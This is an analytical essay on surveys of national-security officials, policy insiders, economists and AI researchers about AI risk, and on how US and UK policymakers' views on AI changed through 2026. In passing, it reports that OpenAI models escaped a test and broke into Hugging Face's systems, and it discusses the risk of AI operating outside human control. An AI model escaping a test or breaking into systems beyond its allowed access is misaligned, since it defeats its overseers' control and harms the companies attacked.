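The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national-security professionals between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors on the National Security Council staff.

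Some 63% of them thought that "AGI-like" systems, which the researchers defined as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, would exist by 2032. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Almost all of them (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

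This is a fairly good sample of the people a president might appoint to senior national-security jobs but a poor one of elected politicians, since only about 16 respondents, including staff, had worked in or for Congress. The published breakdown covers agencies, expertise and years of service but not party, so a forecaster can't tell which respondents the next administration would consider hiring.

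The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They say in an appendix on limitations that this method probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Participants' other answers support that, since 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Many future officials will come to the subject with much less background and may think differently about it.

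The appendix lists other problems. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt pressure to sound responsible. AI was also changing quickly during the survey. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili's remark that the survey closed just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. People who answered a few weeks later might have been more worried about losing control of AI.

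The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supported the survey. It also organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The researchers say they alone are responsible for the analysis, but a sponsor's interests can affect which questions researchers ask and which answers they emphasise.

At the launch, Tkeshelashvili misleadingly said that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them thought it probably wouldn't.

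The summary also highlights that 61% of those who answered two questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive and a retired general, nevertheless refers to "a majority of respondents". Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4%, for example, counts as "at or above" because both figures fall between 1% and 5%. Only the other 25 clearly thought the risk was too high.

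### Policy insiders and local officials

In January 2026, Povaddo (2026), a firm that studies the opinions of policy elites, surveyed 151 "public policy experts" in the United States and 150 in the European Union. Among the American respondents, 92% supported stronger government regulation of AI and 41% said that AI poses an existential threat to humanity. Among the European respondents, the figures were 70% and 29%.

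The transatlantic gap on regulation is hard to interpret. When respondents say whether regulation should increase, they are comparing the rules they want with the rules they have, and Europeans and Americans have different rules. The EU has its AI Act, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. A European who is content with the Act may want stricter rules overall than an American who wants to add a few.

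Povaddo surveyed people who shape, influence or analyse public policy in their daily work. They include lawmakers and their staff, but also advocates and analysts, many of whom will never hold office. The firm recruited them from its own panel and paid for the survey itself. Its president, William Stewart, said that the findings "foreshadow real action", because majorities this large must eventually affect legislation. One survey can't show whether he is right. To test the claim, Povaddo would need to repeat the survey and check whether insiders' opinions changed before the laws did. The firm also has a commercial reason to say that elite opinion predicts policy, since it sells the full results for $500.

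Hatz and colleagues used a better sampling method in their surveys of American local officials before and after ChatGPT's release, drawing random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. Across both years, 80% of those asked supported stricter data-privacy rules, 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 52% wanted audits of hiring systems for bias. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so each figure comes from roughly 330 people.

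These respondents held public office, but they may not be the officials who matter most for AI. About 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel informed enough to make them. The policy questions also had no "don't know" option, so some of the support may come from people with no real opinion.

Few of the survey's respondents are likely to rise to national office. About 70% of those who gave their age were born in 1965 or earlier, so they will be at least 65 by the end of 2030. The survey is probably more useful for understanding how ordinary politicians react to AI than for learning the opinions of future senators.

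### Economists and the public

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) analyses survey answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they answered questions about AI's effects on the American economy and about six possible policies. A team of economists and forecasting researchers ran the survey with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

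The table compares the support they found for four of the policies with the local officials' views in 2022 and 2023. The officials answered differently worded questions, so small differences mean little.

| Policy | Economists | Public | Local officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 64% | Not asked |
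| Universal basic income | 37% | 48% | 24% |
| A government job for anyone who wants one | 14% | 57% | Not asked |

Economists and the public both support retraining, but they differ widely on a job guarantee. Their median forecasts of economic growth to 2030 were almost identical, at 2.5% and 2.4% a year, so different growth expectations don't explain the disagreement. The economists expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other policies, but most didn't support it.

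People who expect the same things from AI can therefore want very different policies. Hatz and colleagues similarly found that Democratic and Republican local officials mostly agreed about AI's likely effects, but the Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. Even if officials come to share experts' beliefs about AI, they may not adopt the policies experts favor.

The local officials were less favourable to universal basic income than either the economists or the public, though closer to the economists, perhaps partly because 57% of the officials were Republicans. The officials also answered at least two years before the economists, so the comparison can't show whether economists' views predict officials' later views.

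Karger and colleagues also asked how likely the United States was to adopt each policy by the end of 2026. The economists' median answers ranged from below 1% for basic income and the job guarantee to 15% for a large federal programme to speed up AI research. Although 72% of the economists supported retraining, their median forecast for its adoption was at most 15%. Some respondents expected such policies to become much more likely in the long run if AI progressed rapidly, but on average the economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a probability of 14%.

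### What worries AI researchers

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies from people working in 92 countries, 77% of them at universities or research organisations. Few of the respondents are likely to become policymakers, so their opinions matter to a forecaster mainly if they persuade future policymakers.

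Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images. Among researchers in universities, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators first, as did 43% of those in industry.

Among people who gave an opinion, support for that option was about 49% both for the researchers and for the British public in an earlier poll. The experts look stricter when all respondents are counted, because 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers, and this lowered the public's support to 37%.

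The survey did not define "open source" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Most of the researchers wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, but O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that both answers depend on how each person understood the terms. To some researchers, "open source" means that anyone can download a model, while others would also require the developer to publish the training data and code. A legislator who wanted to follow the majority would still have to choose a definition.

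Even a clear definition doesn't make surveys comparable. Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI will outperform humans at all tasks was 2047. The median for AGI-like systems in the national-security survey was 2032. This fifteen-year gap can't be read as a simple difference between officials and experts, because the security professionals answered almost three years later, after a period of rapid progress, and "all tasks" is probably a harder standard.

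### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

The most widely quoted finding of O'Donovan and colleagues will probably be that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Differences between the two surveys' questions explain why this figure is so far below Povaddo's 41%.

| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American policy insiders, 2026 | Does AI pose an existential threat to humanity? | 41% said yes |
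| AI researchers, 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| National-security professionals, 2026 | How likely is human extinction from AI within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |
| National-security professionals, 2026 | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% |

The groups surveyed differ, but one person could give answers that seem both alarmed and relaxed without contradicting themselves. That person might believe that AI threatens humanity, put the chance of extinction at 0.5%, and worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. A journalist could describe them as among the 41% who see an existential threat or the 97% who worry most about something else.

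The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the written answers. They put "alignment and control" in a separate category, with 4% of answers, and had others for advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment. Adding all of these to existential risk gives up to 12%, slightly more than the largest single category, malicious use, though the sum may count some answers twice. Malicious use and similar categories, such as misuse, together made up nearly a quarter of the answers.

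In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

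This criticism has some merit, but an open-ended question about people's greatest worry can't measure how likely they think a disaster is. O'Donovan and colleagues also present the 3% as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they argue has put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones. A forecaster should probably look at both kinds of question and be wary of any account that relies on only one.

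### Who replies

Most people invited to these surveys did not take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the survey, and the replies they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. The national-security survey had a much higher response rate, about 32% (111 replies to 350 invitations), though the organisers had chosen whom to invite.

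A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Karger and colleagues found that the economists who took part were younger, more often male and more often European than those invited, and had published less in leading journals. Giving more weight to the under-represented regions and levels of experience changed the results very little, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. The survey took eight hours on average, and economists willing to spend that long on forecasts about AI may well have unusual opinions about it.

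Reversing the arithmetic for officials who favour advisers they agree with shows how much this kind of selection could distort a survey's results. If people who hold some view are $k$ times as likely to take part as people who don't, and a share $s$ of the sample holds it, the share in the wider group is $s/(s + k(1-s))$. The table uses $k = 3$, an invented and fairly pessimistic figure. The data in the second row come from Povaddo, and the data in the other rows come from the national-security survey.

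| View | Share of the sample | Share of the wider group if $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% | 89% |
| The US should regulate AI more strongly | 92% | 79% |
| The US should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% | 34% |
| AI in mass surveillance should be off limits | 52% | 27% |

The two very large majorities remain majorities, while the two smaller ones become minorities. Selection this strong may not have happened, and people probably didn't decide whether to take part based on their views on nuclear weapons. Still, a survey that recruits through networks provides much better evidence of near-unanimous agreement than of a slim majority.

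### When the middle answer describes nobody

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that answers on losing control of AI clustered at both ends of the range, with fewer in the middle, so the median of 33% doesn't mean that most respondents were moderately concerned. Respondents also split evenly on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI-like systems arrived, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

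The spread of expert opinion matters because a government appoints individuals, whose views may be far from the median. Suppose half the candidates for a senior post put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% and half put it at 75%. The average is about 43%, but no candidate holds that view. The appointee will either consider loss of control a remote possibility or expect it, and policy may differ a great deal as a result.

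Averages can also make divided groups look indifferent. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers rated statements about AI systems that might have conscious experiences, from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour). "Governments should pass regulation now" averaged −0.09, and passing it once such systems exist or are about to exist averaged −0.10. Yet the researchers firmly rejected passing no regulation at all, which averaged −1.17.

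One likely explanation is that some wanted rules now and opposed waiting, while others wanted the reverse. The spread of the answers fits this. The standard deviation for regulating now was 1.35, close to the 1.41 it would be if equal numbers had chosen each of the five points on the scale. The public clearly favoured regulating now, at 0.81.

Combining different answers can also make a group look more united than it is. Of the 42 people who answered the national-security survey's questions on cybersecurity, 93% supported some kind of regulatory standard for AI. But 36% preferred federal minimum rules combined with rules for each industry, 31% preferred industry rules alone, and 26% preferred mandatory federal rules across all industries. Congress would have to choose a specific version, and no version was preferred by a majority.

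### Confidential answers and public positions

The Institute for Security and Technology promised its respondents confidentiality, which probably made serving officials more candid. Their answers may therefore differ from what they say in public.

The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Almost half of the survey's respondents with government experience had served in that department, yet only 29% of all respondents favoured speed over safety, and 2% did so strongly. Another 32% favoured safety, and 38% wanted a balance.

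This gap may exist because many respondents have left government and the people now in charge disagree with them. Or some serving officials may privately doubt a policy that they defend at work. Nobody outside the research team can tell which explanation is right, because the results don't link answers to names or posts.

If the doubters have left the department, their views will matter only if a later president brings them back. If they still work there, its position could change quickly after an accident or a change of leadership, because few officials would need to change their minds. Until then, their confidential answers would be a poor guide to what they tell a congressional committee.

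### Nuclear decisions and acceptable risk

Support for human control of nuclear weapons is among the views in these surveys most likely to carry over into policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, much like the rule that 96% of their respondents supported. Such a rule is easy to write into a bill and doesn't require the armed forces to give up anything they currently rely on. During the Cold War, whether a proposal required such a sacrifice made a large difference to how far governments followed arms controllers.

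However, the survey's accuracy is little evidence of foresight. American policy already reserved launch decisions for humans, so predicting no change would have been just as accurate.

Agreement weakens where AI might be useful to the military. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Of the survey's 42 respondents on nuclear weapons, half thought the risks of using AI in the wider system of nuclear command, control and communications outweighed the benefits, 21% were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. The dangers they ranked highest included mistaken or ambiguous warnings produced with AI's help, and people trusting a machine too readily when time is short. A president could therefore make the final decision, as 96% want, but base it on a false alarm from an AI system.

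Smaller majorities backed limits that the armed forces have more reason to resist. About 56% wanted to ban AI from using lethal force without human authorisation, and 52% wanted to ban its use in mass surveillance. Contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt the most advanced models faster. So far, these majorities have predicted the executive branch's actions poorly.

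Respondents disagreed much more about acceptable risk. The researchers asked how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents said less than 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

A forecaster can't use these answers to predict what limit a government will set. The government may never set one, since officials can require safety tests without agreeing on how much danger is tolerable. If an official has to decide whether a particular risk is worth taking, the decision will depend heavily on which of these people holds the post.

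## Did expert opinion foresee the change in policymakers' views on AI?

Most surveys of AI experts are too recent to compare with what officials came to think later. But experts have been making predictions and recommendations about AI policy for more than a decade, and the American government has changed course several times since 2021. For most of these changes, there is some record of what experts said beforehand. A fair test can use only that record, because after Congress became alarmed about AI in September 2026, it was easy to find someone who had predicted it.

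### Predictions from 2013

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI just fine. His tentative answer was "probably not". He collected other people's opinions in *Elites and AI* and warned that they didn't represent any particular group. One reader added that the sample was "very locally biased".

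Some of the opinions were specific enough to compare with later events. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought mainstream elites might scramble at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to make a difference. Something similar happened in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace and some members of Congress proposed a pause. But Dai wrote only that this "may" happen, so he wouldn't have been wrong if Congress had not reacted, and nobody can yet judge whether these efforts came too late.

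Paul Christiano was more optimistic. He expected people to realise, perhaps years in advance, that machines broadly competitive with humans were coming, and he expected governments to become more concerned about safety as this happened. This describes the general direction since 2023 well, but not the reversal in 2025.

The economist James Miller worried that the United States and China would race to build superhuman AI even if both knew haste was dangerous, because each would fear the other was going faster. Another economist, Robin Hanson, called Miller's assumptions extreme. Yet the fear of losing a race to China became one of the main arguments against regulating AI in 2026. Miller was mostly describing rival militaries, but companies have done most of the racing so far.

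Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic about how policymakers would handle AI because powerful people tend to be rational and information was becoming easier to find. MIRI then asked Sinick to study how policymakers had handled comparable problems, and the early results were less encouraging. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six ways in which a historical case could resemble the arrival of AGI, such as unpredictable timing and the need for global coordination. The 2008 financial crisis was the most worrying case Sinick examined. Senior officials had dismissed warnings about excessive borrowing, and nobody managed some risks because they fell outside every agency's remit. After what MIRI described as a shallow investigation, Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would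 deal with AI successfully.

Almost none of these predictions had a date or a probability, so Brier scores can't be calculated for them. The collection also included both optimists and pessimists, so somebody in it was bound to look right. The same was true of the rival camps of nuclear strategists in 1960. A forecaster reading the collection in 2013 could reasonably have expected governments to become worried eventually, but would have found almost nothing about which officials would worry first or what they would do.

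### Chip controls, 2021–22

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made much more specific recommendations. Congress created it in 2018, members of Congress and cabinet secretaries chose the commissioners, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its final report appeared in March 2021, with details in its *Blueprint for Action*. The commissioners thought export controls on algorithms would probably fail because algorithms were so widely available. But China depended on foreign machines to make advanced chips, and only a few countries made those machines.

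On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration imposed export controls that went further than the commission had recommended. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls them the most expansive in decades.

| | Commission, March 2021 | Government, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny China high-end lithography machines, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Restrict a wider range of advanced American equipment, without waiting for those allies |
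| AI chips | Stop high-end chips from being used for mass surveillance, and make sellers report sales to China | Require a licence to sell the most powerful chips to anyone in China, and normally refuse it |
| Aim | Stay two generations ahead | Build "as large of a lead as possible" |

The quotation is from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as reported by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the new policy as an attempt to push China's chip technology below its existing level, whereas earlier US governments had only tried to stay ahead.

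The commissioners had also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could badly damage the American chip industry. The government took some care to avoid this. The 2022 rules covered only chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so they did not apply to the chips in games consoles.

The commission anticipated the direction of policy and the importance of chipmaking equipment 19 months ahead, but its advice on AI chips was a poor guide to what the government did. Anyone extending the existing trend would also have expected tighter controls, because Washington had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from much of the world's advanced chipmaking.

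In 2020, Carrick Flynn of CSET reviewed the options in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the experts also joined the government. Jason Matheny, a commissioner and CSET's first director, took a senior White House post in 2021, and Saif Khan, also of CSET, joined the National Security Council staff. The match between expert advice and policy probably owes a good deal to these appointments, as the Nunn-Lugar programme did to similar ones in the 1990s.

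### The extinction statement and Bletchley, 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Five months later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

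The experts' lead over governments was shorter than the five months it appears to be. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed existential risk with the three company heads six days before the statement came out, and in April his government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. Ministers and experts had both just seen ChatGPT become famous, which may explain much of their agreement. Someone who assumed that policymakers' views would stay the same would still have missed the change, because in March the British government had promised light-touch regulation in a white paper.

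The statement proposed no policy, so it did not help predict what governments would do about the risk. The governments at Bletchley signed a non-binding declaration. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

American legislators were also paying attention to AI, but mainly to issues other than extinction. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, arranged three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" with outside speakers, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* found that Republicans were far more likely to raise competition with China in that year's hearings, while Democrats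 more often raised discrimination, misinformation and jobs.

### The turn of 2025

A forecast that policymakers would keep the views they expressed at Bletchley would have been wrong within 15 months. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to.

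As far as the surveys show, AI experts hadn't become less worried. In the United States, the presidency had passed to the Republicans, whose July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order. A forecaster who gave Trump a 50% chance of winning and expected him to keep that promise would have put the chance of repeal at about 50%. That is a far better forecast than one that assumed policy would follow the experts.

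Party promises were a worse guide in Britain. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government has not passed such a law, and in February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The parties in Congress cooperated more on AI before Trump's return. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. In mid-2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classified 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans in that group were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, blamed the president's hands-off approach for much of the change.

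The classifications were somewhat unstable. When NOTUS asked members to check their own, nervous press officers persuaded it to move about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". Still, a forecaster in mid-2026 had good reason to expect the parties to keep diverging.

A few members of Congress resisted the trend. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would stop companies from deploying advanced AI until it met criteria set by a federal testing programme. PYMNTS noted that the bill ran counter to White House policy. AIP's entry for the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists a single co-sponsor.

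### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and posted on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed with him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years", as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

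Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. They wanted quite different things, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) sets out:

- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted developers to be able to shut their systems down.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted audits, and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
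- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on superintelligence.
- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wanted a federal standards agency to work out how to track and control AI agents.

Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the first two bills, because their sponsors had already introduced them in July. That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the resignation does seem to have helped prompt Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune to begin negotiating a safety bill. Sources told the news site Semafor that Coxon was a large part of the reason, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Thune led the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chaired the committee responsible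 for commerce, so their interest mattered more than most members'.

Not every member of Congress was persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race to China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Moran, though a sponsor of the shutdown bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" policymaking. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their credibility.

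The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save the lawmaker's staff from learning the subject. Sinick had described almost this attitude in 2013, when he worried that officials would leave AI risk to somebody else.

A communications adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* thought most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before. That may be true of the House, but senators had several chances to hear from them at Schumer's AI forums. The message wasn't new either, since Amodei and hundreds of researchers had signed the statement on AI extinction risk more than three years earlier. But the circumstances had changed. AI agents had just hacked a company, an insider had given up his equity to speak out, and an election was eight weeks away.

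OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for national safety rules that week. Members may have been responding to a large company as much as to worried scientists, and the two were asking for similar things.

The House had only a few working days left before the election. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that, a week after Coxon's post, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on the bill they had introduced a year earlier. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that consensus was hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation.

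### Two counts of Congress

Two studies used language models to count concerned members of Congress, one before these events and one after. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) used one model to search for every member's statements about AI and another to score them. In November, after the election, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) graded members of the next Congress.

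| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted | Members who take AGI seriously | Members whose statements take catastrophic risk seriously |
| Which Congress | The one then sitting | The next one |
| Human checking | Spot checks | Nearly all senators, fewer representatives |
| Senators | 7 | 42 |
| Representatives | 14 | 120 |

The two lists measure different things, so they don't show that concern grew almost eightfold in ten months. Someone can believe that AGI is coming and worry only that China will build it first. Roe placed 7 of the 21 members roughly in that category, including Senator Pete Ricketts and Representative Nancy Mace. Without those 7, the January total falls to 14, of whom 5 were senators.

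The January list also missed people. In late 2024, five senators introduced a bill that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* called the first detailed legislation to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI. Four of them, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, were still in the Senate in January 2026, but none was on Roe's list. The search had found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, though some of them may have had opinions about it.

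Amram counted members who "have made statements" about catastrophic risk. Such a count tends to rise because politicians make new statements more often than they retract old ones. Part of the increase is surely real, since dozens of members said alarming things in September that they hadn't said before. Measuring that part would require applying the same set of grades to both dates.

### Conversion or replacement?

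Neither total separates returning members from newcomers. However, the two Senate counts differ by 35, and only about 35 of the 100 seats were up for election in 2026. For newcomers to account for the whole difference, nearly all of those seats would have had to pass from a member missing from the January list to a concerned newcomer. That is almost impossible, because sitting senators were defending most of them. Most of the rise must come from senators who were already in office or from the change in method.

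Individual cases help to show whether the members or the method changed. Chris Van Hollen, a senator since 2017, was not on the January list. In September 2026 he called for urgent talks with China on AI safety, and in November he had an A. He either changed his mind or began to say what he already thought. Schumer was also missing in January and had a B in November, but he had organised the 2023 forums, so he can hardly have been new to the subject. The change of method is the more likely explanation in his case.

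Cruz's change is harder to interpret. In 2025 he championed the ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and in September 2026 he called the risks "scary stuff" and negotiated over a federal safety bill. The evidence that he changed his mind about the danger is stronger than the evidence that he changed his mind about regulation, because he may have preferred one national rule to fifty state ones all along.

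Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal and Lieu were already on the January list and continued to work on AI. Some of the lawmakers who departed had also taken AI seriously. Mitt Romney, who led the 2024 bill on extreme risks, left the Senate in January 2025. Nancy Pelosi, who had told Magaziner in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face, did not run again in 2026.

Van Hollen is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats. Because a leader decides which bills get time, replacing one could have more effect than adding ten new members with a grade of B.

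### Attention and opinion

The public's views hardly changed over this period. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 2026, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that the share was roughly the same in August 2025, before the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in May 2023, 61% said that AI could threaten civilisation.

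Yet 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was bad for society had risen from 36% in August to 39%. With about 1,200 people in each survey, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in eight.

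Attention to AI therefore seems to have risen much more than concern about it. The distinction matters for counting politicians too, because a count of statements combines the two. Suppose that 50 senators were privately worried about AI in both January and November (an invented figure). If only 14% of them had said so in public by January, and 84% had by November, the counts would be

$$50 \times 0.14 = 7 \quad\text{and}\quad 50 \times 0.84 = 42,$$

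exactly the observed numbers, without a single conversion. The real story is presumably a mixture, but a forecaster who treated the whole increase as new belief would expect it to last longer than it might. Politicians can stop talking about AI as quickly as they started.

A yes-or-no poll question doesn't measure how much people care about an issue. Someone who said in 2025 that AI could get out of control may have cared much more about it a year later but would still have given the same answer. Questions about priorities are a better measure. When Ipsos (2026) asked Americans in late August to name the country's most important problem, 22% said the economy, and AI was not among the reported categories. Even if everyone in the "other" category had meant AI, its share would have been only 7%. Representative Bill Foster said in September that voters in his district consistently raised AI as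 one of their top issues, "if not the top issue". Both could be true, since people who approach a physicist in Congress probably aren't typical voters, and the Ipsos survey came before Coxon's warning.

By October, pollsters reported that the public wanted Congress to do more about AI. About 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Republican voters were thus much closer to the experts than most Republican leaders were. On same-sex marriage, Republican voters had similarly been much closer to Democrats than most Republican leaders were.

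### Presidents and prime ministers

Trump's position is easier to follow because he held the same office throughout, so any change can't be explained by a new person taking over. On September 14 he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Fifteen days later he signed an accord with Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, in which the companies agreed to safety principles and to work with independent auditors. The accord was voluntary and, as CNA noted, stated no consequences for companies that didn't comply. He also set up an AI task force in early October.

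Trump's tone kept softening for a while. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

A simpler reading than a conversion and a relapse is that he opposed binding rules for the whole industry all along, but changed what he was willing to say and do short of them. He had spoken in favour of "kill switches" even before September. On this reading, a persistence forecast would have been right about legislation and wrong about almost everything else, including the June order that cut off access to two of Anthropic's models.

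Britain moved back towards the concerns of 2023 under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In a speech on November 30, 2026, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Many of the signatories of 2023 held views close to his warning, but a forecaster in February 2025 would have had little reason to expect it from a British prime minister.

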